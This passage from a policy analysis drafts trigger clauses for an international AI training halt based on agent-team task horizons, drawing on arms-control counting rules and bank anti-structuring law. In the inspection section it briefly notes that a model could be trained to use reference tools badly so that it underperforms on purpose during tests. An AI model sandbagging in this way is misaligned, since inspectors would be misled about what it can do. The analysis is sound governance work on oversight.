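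Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, also used ProgramBench and found that teams beat single agents, but at three to seven times the cost. They deliberately did not match budgets, so their finding doesn't conflict with the equal-cost result. The two studies disagree about where teams help, since Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks. Their single agents used a lower reasoning setting and made only about 20 tool calls per task, so they may have left even easy programs unfinished.

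Samway and colleagues also varied which stages of the work the lead agent delegated to workers. Delegating only the planning scored the same as delegating every stage, at half the cost. In this benchmark, planning mostly means working out what the original program does, which many agents can do at once. Cheap workers were also useful for planning, but when they wrote the code, the team scored lower than one strong agent alone.

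### Gains that depend on the task

The widest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), covers more than software. It compares single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. It equalizes the maximum number of reasoning rounds across all the agents in a system, which limits extra work but doesn't guarantee equal token use.

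| Kind of task | Change in average score with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Software repair | 2% to 15% lower |
| Command-line work | 19% lower with one design, 2% higher with another |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

In the financial tasks, agents could study company filings, news and other sources at the same time, but the Minecraft tasks had nothing useful to divide. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though a third agent could have done everything itself. Teams also tended to reduce performance once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and most of the tasks are short, so the percentages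 are a poor guide to month-long work.

Teams also showed no advantage on questions that require several linked facts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents matched or beat the teams in three model families. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message based on a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so handoffs between agents can only preserve or lose information. This argument is strongest when one agent can read and use all the material, and weaker for a long project that would overload a single context.

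The best evidence for teams at an equal budget comes from tasks where software scores every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 12 hours each on 12 such tasks, including proving theorems, exploiting a browser and speeding up code for AI chips. On 10 of the 12 tasks, the best result from ten teams of ten, whose members shared discoveries on a forum, beat the best from 100 separate agents. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

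If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N attempts has an expected score of:

V = μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation and a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. On a task of classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. Since a(100) is about 2.51, the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and a(10) is about 1.54, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Sharing raises the average by more than having fewer attempts reduces the gain from picking the best. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best.

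On the same task, doubling a single agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score by only 0.7 points, while two agents working together for 6 hours gained 5.4. Wang and colleagues also compared teams of the small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, on a budget equal to the price of five Sol runs. The teams won on four of eight tasks. If frontier training were halted, people could therefore make up some of the lost progress by running weaker models in teams, at least on work that software can score.

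Wang and colleagues found that adding a manager made their teams worse, but Cursor's agents made little progress without one. Each of Wang's agents worked on a complete solution in its own workspace, so nobody had to assign parts, while Cursor's agents were all changing one shared program. Carlini's 16 agents also shared a program, but they coped without a manager until they reached the kernel, perhaps because each agent could work on a different failing test.

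More agents also bring more overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on app-building tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This measures efficiency and doesn't show that larger teams fail more often.

### The missing team horizon

None of these experiments or projects reports a task horizon for an agent team. The nearest figure is METR's horizon for GPT-5 in Triframe, but in that scaffold, copies of the model choose one action at a time instead of dividing up a job.

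The published team scores can't be converted into time horizons, because the benchmarks don't give timed human work for each task and a program that passes 80% of its hidden tests has not succeeded on 80% of attempts. If a team raised the success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks near a single agent's horizon, it would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 on GPT-5's curve. The hypothetical model M's horizon is four times longer with a team, which would require a much larger effect than the controlled coding studies found at any level of spending.

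Cost is one obstacle to measuring a team's horizon. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of subagents on long coding tasks, reports that running a benchmark once can cost $11,354. The study therefore used only a quarter of the tasks in each long benchmark.

### Checkable software and open-ended research

Much of the loophole has already appeared in practice for software that people can specify and test. In the compiler project, agents with a horizon of about 12 hours together produced something that would take a person weeks or months, for less than many engineers earn in that time. Agents did the same on a larger scale in the Bun port, under an engineer's close supervision. A treaty with a 40-hour cutoff for single agents would have allowed both projects, because both models' measured horizons were below the cutoff.

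It is much less certain that these jobs required teams. Many short sessions, good tests and a written record of progress may account for most of the success, and one agent in a suitable scaffold could have all three. Inspectors testing such an agent would still need a large token budget, because building the compiler took about 130 times the 16 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5 for one attempt. A test at METR's usual budget would have missed this ability, however many agents it used.

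None of these cases demonstrated the loophole for open-ended research. People gave every team its goal, and nearly every team had a working example, a test suite or a scorer it could use to check its progress. The Salesforce project came closest, but it reproduced a published result, so the original researchers had already chosen the question and shown that it had an answer.

But much of AI research is itself checkable software. In three of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents had to speed up code for AI chips, and on two of them the best team beat the best single agent by more than 30%. Faster code lets each chip do more training. A team of agents could therefore speed up parts of AI development that a halt is meant to slow, even if the team could not choose a worthwhile research question.

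## Draft trigger clauses tested on the same cases

A treaty meant to prevent work like the C compiler and the Bun port needs a way to count what agents do in configurations that inspectors never tested. Arms negotiators faced a similar problem when they had to count warheads they could not see, as did bank regulators when customers split one large cash payment into several small ones.

### Counting every missile of a type

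In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each hit a separate target. Both governments wanted to limit these missiles, but neither could tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a report for Congress, describes the rule the United States therefore argued for, under the slogan "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", which was to presume that a missile carried the largest number of warheads seen in tests.

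The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), usually called SALT II, limits launchers for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The United States signed it but never ratified it. If either side has developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, all launchers of that type count towards the limit, except those used for tests and training. A missile type counts as MIRVed once it has flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if it has also flown with one. Launchers stay in the count until their owner dismantles or destroys them, or removes them by another agreed procedure.

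This rule overcounts on purpose. *SALT MIRV Verification*, a 1976 memorandum by Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, describes 180 Soviet launchers at two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The Americans associated this type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, but Soviet negotiators said most of the launchers held single-warhead missiles and wanted the fields treated as a special case. SALT II counts every launcher at both fields as MIRVed.

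Overcounting can also change what governments build. Lowenthal worked out what would happen if a later treaty limited warheads and used the same presumption. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, but had tested the missile with seven. Its 1,650 warheads would therefore have counted as 3,850, which would have given the country a reason to load seven on each missile.

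In an AI treaty, the "type" would be a set of weights. If anyone showed that a model crossed the cutoff in some scaffold or team, every copy would count as over it, including one that answers simple questions for a shop. Inspectors would not need to find out how each customer runs the model.

The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to missiles, whose tests are visible from a distance. According to testimony that Lowenthal cites, a missile needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it, and the other side could monitor enough of them. A company can test an agent team inside a data center without anyone outside noticing.

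Exemptions would be harder too. SALT II exempts an aircraft from being counted as a heavy bomber if visible differences show that it can't do a heavy bomber's job, and the Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft such differences. A company could restrict a model to short conversations, but outsiders couldn't see that software setting, and the company could quickly reverse it.

The parties would also have to define "type". Under SALT II, a missile is new if its length, diameter or weight differs by more than 5% from those already tested, or if it has a different number of stages or kind of propellant. A percentage threshold would not work for model weights, because a little extra training can change almost all of them slightly. A treaty could instead count a modified model as the same type as the one it started from.

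Later arms inspectors could look inside the missiles. Under the 2010 New START treaty, they verified the actual number of warheads instead of presuming the maximum, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A type rule substitutes for that kind of access, so the parties to an AI treaty could relax the rule if they let inspectors see how customers run models.

### Adding up split payments

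US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under *Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in or out totals more than $10,000 in a business day. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to split transactions to evade a report. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

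Customers are guilty of structuring only if they meant to evade reporting, and a bank's duty depends on what it knows. FFIEC's *Structuring*, guidance from the council that coordinates US bank examiners, explains that the ban covers any amounts, at any number of banks, on any number of days. But if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, bank staff should look into it without assuming evasion.

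An AI treaty could add up the work that agents do for one operator and forbid operators to divide a job to stay under the cutoff. If forty agents each wrote a 4-hour piece of the same program, the parties would count this as one 160-hour job. This addresses the loophole directly, but several parts of the cash rule work only because cash is simple.

A treaty could add up only pieces of work that depend on one another, because a thousand unrelated one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task under METR's rule. Deposits are simpler to add, since two of $6,000 make $12,000 whatever they are for. Businesses that receive cash face a milder version of the treaty's problem, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires them to report instalments on "two or more related transactions" together.

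Purpose would also be harder to prove. People who build software with agents normally divide the work because short pieces are easier to check, so the division alone is not evidence that they were trying to avoid a halt.

Regulators have more useful experience in deciding when separate companies count as one person. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays another's bills. Treaty inspectors could likewise presume that separate accounts run separate agents, unless the accounts share files, a planner or a source of money.

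A case put to FinCEN resembles an AI team built from two companies' models. A customer gave $7,000 to each of two agents of a money transmitter on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the transmitter knew about both. In a mixed AI team, each provider sees only the work its own model does, so the duty to add up the work would have to fall on the operator.

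The aggregation rule suits a reporting duty better than a trigger, because a bank that adds up payments only has to file a form, whereas a halt would stop an industry. Operators could report any job on which their agents used more than 2 billion tokens, about as many as the C compiler took, and inspectors could then decide which teams to measure. The treaty parties would have to revise that number regularly. The banks' $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, and US lawmakers of both parties want to raise it, according to Roland (2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

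### Five illustrative clauses

These clauses are illustrations that no government has proposed. All use 50% horizons on an agreed task suite. When a clause is triggered, every party must stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. People may keep using existing models.

1. **Reference scaffold.** The halt begins when any model reaches a 160-hour horizon in the published reference scaffold, with 250 million tokens for each attempt.
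2. **Best scaffold with a margin.** The halt begins when any model reaches an 80-hour horizon, half the 160-hour cutoff, in the best scaffold inspectors know of. The scaffold may run only one copy of the model and use 250 million tokens for each attempt.
3. **Fixed team.** The halt begins when a standard team of 22 copies of one model reaches a 160-hour horizon, with 2.5 billion tokens for each attempt and no human help.
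4. **Type rule.** A model counts as over the cutoff once any scaffold or team that includes it reaches a 160-hour horizon without human help. The halt begins when inspectors confirm the result.
5. **Lower cutoff with a compute limit.** No party may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The halt begins when any model reaches a 40-hour horizon in the reference scaffold, with 250 million tokens for each attempt.

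The token budgets are rough. At the same number of tokens per hour as AISI's simulated network attack, a 160-hour task would need about 240 million tokens. The team gets ten times the single agent's budget. The 40-hour cutoff in the last clause is a quarter of 160 because the hypothetical model M reaches four times as many hours in a team as in the plain scaffold. The compute limit is twice the size of the largest known training run, so it would not stop frontier training when the treaty took effect.

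The first four clauses share a 160-hour cutoff but would start the halt at very different times. The next table begins from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models and treats that figure as a reference-scaffold result. It assumes that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and that every model gains as much as M does from a better scaffold (1.5 times) and from a team (four times).

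| Clause | Horizon in the reference scaffold when the clause fires | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scaffold | 160 hours | 9.2 months |
| Best scaffold with a margin | 53 hours | 3.5 months |
| Fixed team | 40 hours | 2 months |
| Type rule | 27 hours, if the best team anyone runs gains a factor of six | Already reached |
| Lower cutoff with a compute limit | 40 hours | 2 months |

A government that chose the type rule because it is simple might therefore be agreeing to halt as soon as someone measured a large enough team.

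### Setting the margin by breakout time

Negotiators could choose the margin in the best-scaffold clause using an approach from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. That agreement limited Iran's uranium and equipment so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb. This "breakout time" was meant to let other governments notice and respond. An AI agreement could likewise start the halt far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a set amount of time to reach it.

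Suppose that 160 hours is the dangerous level, that governments need R months to detect and stop a secret training project, and that such a project would double its horizon every d months. The margin must then be a factor of at least 2^(R/d). With R at 12 months, it depends heavily on how fast the secret project could work:

| Secret project's doubling time | Margin needed for 12 months' warning | Measured horizon that starts the halt | Warning from a margin of 2 |
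|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.1 | 16 hours | 3.6 months |
| 6 months | 4 | 40 hours | 6 months |
| 12 months | 2 | 80 hours | 12 months |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 113 hours | 24 months |

The margin of 2 in the illustrative clause is enough only if a secret project would progress less than a third as fast as the frontier does now. That is plausible if inspectors control most of the chips. If a secret project could match today's pace, the halt should have started at a task horizon of 16 hours, which public models have already passed.

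A fixed margin is less safe than the table suggests, for two reasons. Permitted models can help with AI research, so a higher cutoff gives a violator better tools. Scaffolds may also keep improving during the halt. If better scaffolds and secret training each doubled the horizon in 12 months, a year's warning would need a margin of 4. Since all these rates are guesses, governments that need one year to respond might reasonably aim for an estimated two or three years of warning.

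Breakout time also shrinks as the world builds more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret advance takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other power has less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement is sustainable only through month 18.9. The parties could slow the loss of breakout time by limiting chip production. Otherwise they would have to lower the permitted level over time, and developers might have to withdraw or delete models they had been allowed to keep.

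### Five cases

In each case, an AI system becomes more capable without any new training.

- **New scaffold.** A small software firm publishes a scaffold that raises an old model's best horizon from 60 hours to 90.
- **500 agents.** An operator runs 500 copies of one model on a single job. Each copy is far below the cutoff.
- **Two countries.** An operator builds a team in which an American model plans the work and a Chinese model writes the code.
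- **People do the splitting.** An engineer divides a job into parts, specifies how they fit together and gives them to copies of M.
- **Old open weights.** Someone runs 1,000 copies of a model whose weights its developer published two years earlier.

Testing the clauses requires numbers, so the next table gives each case hypothetical horizons in hours. For the two-country case, it lists the American model first.

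| Case | Reference scaffold | Best single-agent scaffold | Standard team of 22 | What people actually run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | 38 | 90 | 130 | 90 |
| 500 agents | 44 | 66 | 170 | 300 |
| Two countries | 32 and 30 | 48 and 45 | 120 and 110 | 175 |
| People do the splitting | 30 | 45 | 120 | 170, with the engineer |
| Old open weights | 28 | 40 | 100 | 165 |

On these numbers, the clauses give the following results.

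| Case | Reference scaffold | Best scaffold with a margin | Fixed team | Type rule | Lower cutoff with a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 500 agents | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two countries | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| People do the splitting | No | No | No | No | No |
| Old open weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The reference-scaffold clause never fires in these cases, because nothing in them changes its test result. It would fire when a newer model reached 160 hours in the reference scaffold. By then, if M's ratio held, the standard team's horizon would be 640 hours.

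The best-scaffold clause fires only for the new scaffold. It fires while the model is still at 90 hours, well before the type rule would. If the small firm's customers then put the new scaffold into a team, the type rule might fire as well.

Three clauses fire for the 500 agents. The fixed-team clause and the lower cutoff fire when inspectors first test the model, before the operator has built anything. The type rule fires only after somebody has found and measured the large team. Testing a model in a standard team of 22 can therefore trigger a clause before a much larger team is built, as long as models that do well in large teams also do well in small ones.

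The standard-team test misses the two-country team because it uses one model in every role. Under the type rule, both models count as over the cutoff. If the halt applied only to the developer responsible, each government would blame the other's model. Inspectors could check which model was responsible by rerunning the team with one model in every role. The team reaches 120 hours with only the American model and 110 with only the Chinese one, so on these figures it needs both to cross the cutoff. Identifying the responsible model is less urgent if the halt binds every party.

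No clause fires when an engineer splits the work. The type rule would fire if it allowed human help, but then a good enough engineer could probably get almost any model over the threshold. A duty to report large jobs would at least alert inspectors to the project.

If the lower cutoff were reduced to 28 hours, it would fire in all five cases. But public models have already reached 27 hours, and at the current pace they would pass 28 within a week.

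### What inspectors must see

The clauses differ most in how much access inspectors need to other people's software and records.

| Clause | Weights | Software | Logs | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scaffold | To run the test | The reference scaffold | Of the test | For the test |
| Best scaffold with a margin | To run many tests | Public scaffolds and developers' internal ones | Of the tests | For many tests |
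| Fixed team | To run the test | The standard team's software | Of the test | About ten times as much per attempt |
| Type rule | To repeat a reported result, including with modified versions | Any scaffold or team software in use | Of customers' agents | For tests, plus records of customers' use |
| Lower cutoff with a compute limit | To run the test | The reference scaffold | Of the test and of training runs | For the test |

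Inspectors need access to the model's weights under every clause, though they could run tests on the developer's own servers. They also need to know that the developer hasn't trained the model on the test tasks or taught it to use the reference tools badly. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine the training data of monitored runs, subject to restrictions, which would help them check for both.

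Testing agent teams costs the most. With 1,000 runs per model, about as many as METR uses, the reference-scaffold clause allows up to 250 billion tokens and the fixed-team clause up to 2.5 trillion. At the C compiler project's price per token, reaching those limits would cost about $2.4 million and $24 million per model. Governments could afford that, but retesting dozens of models would strain a small inspectorate.

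The lower cutoff requires less human work. Inspectors timing three people on each of thirty tasks would need 3,600 hours of skilled work if the tasks averaged 40 hours, and 14,400 if they averaged 160. A suite of shorter tasks would also be easier to replace once its contents leaked.

The type rule requires the most intrusive inspection, because the threshold can be crossed on any customer's computer. Proposals for AI treaties offer little help with this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include reports on the use of computing power. Other measures include cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work. But the paper's categories cover chips and their workloads, and none deals specifically with scaffolds or records of what a group of agents did.

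Cloud companies could keep such records for agents on their servers. The logs would contain customers' programs, business plans and private messages, so companies would resist handing them over. Governments that use agents for secret work would resist too. Inspectors could begin with totals, such as tokens per account, and ask for logs only when a total was unusually high.

Open weights leave a bigger gap, because anyone can run them on private chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They also report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. A team of 1,000 agents would probably need far fewer than 10,000 chips, so inspectors might never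 find it unless its operator publicized it.

### What a training halt could still stop

A halt under a horizon trigger can prevent only the successors of the model that sets it off, but those successors may matter much more. If developers kept training for another year after releasing the open-weight model with a 28-hour horizon, single-agent horizons would grow tenfold at the current pace, to about 280 hours. The 1,000-agent team multiplies the old model's horizon by about six, and the same multiplier would bring the new model to roughly 1,650 hours. An old model can trigger either the best-scaffold clause or the type rule, and a halt on new training would be worthwhile in both cases.

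If a halt is already in force, these clauses add nothing when another old model crosses the cutoff. The 90-hour scaffold would remain on sale, and the open weights would remain on thousands of computers. A treaty that also restricted deployment could require companies to withdraw models they host. Under the type rule, this would be very disruptive, because once a large team using a model crossed the cutoff, every ordinary use of that model would count as over it too. As with the Minuteman missiles, customers would have less reason to keep their own teams small, because they would get no credit for it.

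The reference-scaffold and fixed-team clauses mainly affect new models. Under both, developers can predict when they must stop training, and inspectors need not follow every product that customers build. The fixed-team clause stops training sooner for models that delegate well. Neither clause would limit what people later do with models that have passed.

Only the compute limit can stop a model from being trained, because inspectors can apply it before training starts. The 40-hour cutoff covers the risk that better training methods produce a dangerous model with fewer operations. The cutoff also leaves some room for later gains from teams, but this room is limited. At M's ratio, a model measured at 39 hours could pass and then reach 156 hours in the standard team.

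### Halts that begin without cause

Measurement error, which is large for long tasks, could trigger a halt under any of the five clauses. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With the same relative uncertainty, a model measured at 160 hours could have a true horizon between about 70 and 880 hours. METR's newer, harder tasks may narrow the range, but the treaty would still have to specify which end of the range counts.

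| Rule for starting the halt | Measured horizon at which the halt starts | Time from 27 hours at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start if the horizon might be over 160 hours | 29 hours | Under two weeks |
| Start if the best estimate is over 160 hours | 160 hours | 9.2 months |
| Start only if the horizon is almost certainly over 160 hours | 362 hours | 13.5 months |

Governments would prefer the earliest date if they fear losing control of AI and the latest if they fear a needless halt. The dates are so uncertain that disagreement about the burden of proof would matter more than the choice between a scaffold test and a team test. Testing AI on more long tasks with measured human completion times would narrow the range of dates.

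A change in measurement method could also trigger a halt. If inspectors adopted ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts after the treaty took effect, a model measured at 109 to 125 hours could move to 160 hours with no change in its abilities. The parties should agree on such methods before anyone tests a model near the cutoff.

Under the best-scaffold clause, the parties accept some needless halts in return for warning time. A model that reached 80 hours might never get past 100, and the parties would have stopped training for nothing. A reviewable halt would reduce the training time lost. For example, inspectors could spend three months trying to improve the model's scaffold and let training resume if the horizon levelled off far below 160 hours.

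The lower cutoff is likely to trigger the halt too early for models that work badly in teams. It assumes a fourfold gain, but the controlled coding studies found that teams often added little at equal cost. If a team extended a model's horizon by a factor of only 1.5, the halt would begin when the team could manage 60 hours. The fixed-team clause avoids this error by measuring the gain, but it can trigger a halt when a team reaches 160 hours on software with good tests and is still poor at the open-ended research that worried the parties. The parties could require the team to cross the threshold on research tasks too.

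The type rule has the most ways to misfire, because anyone can build the team that crosses the cutoff. A government behind in AI could spend heavily on a huge team built from a rival's model to stop the rival's training. A weak model could also count as dangerous merely because a strong model in the same team got the team over the cutoff. A cap on the budget would limit the first problem, and the test with one model in every role would expose much of the second.

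Drafters would also have to avoid copying SALT II too closely. For missiles, one test flight with two or more warheads was enough to count the whole type, because it showed that the missile could carry them. One completed job is much weaker evidence of what an AI can do. An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 19% chance of completing a 160-hour job, as calculated earlier, so ten attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. If a single success were enough, someone could probably trigger the halt with today's public models. The clause would have to require a success rate of at least 50% on tasks that inspectors had chosen in advance, and operators would have to report their failures as well as their successes.
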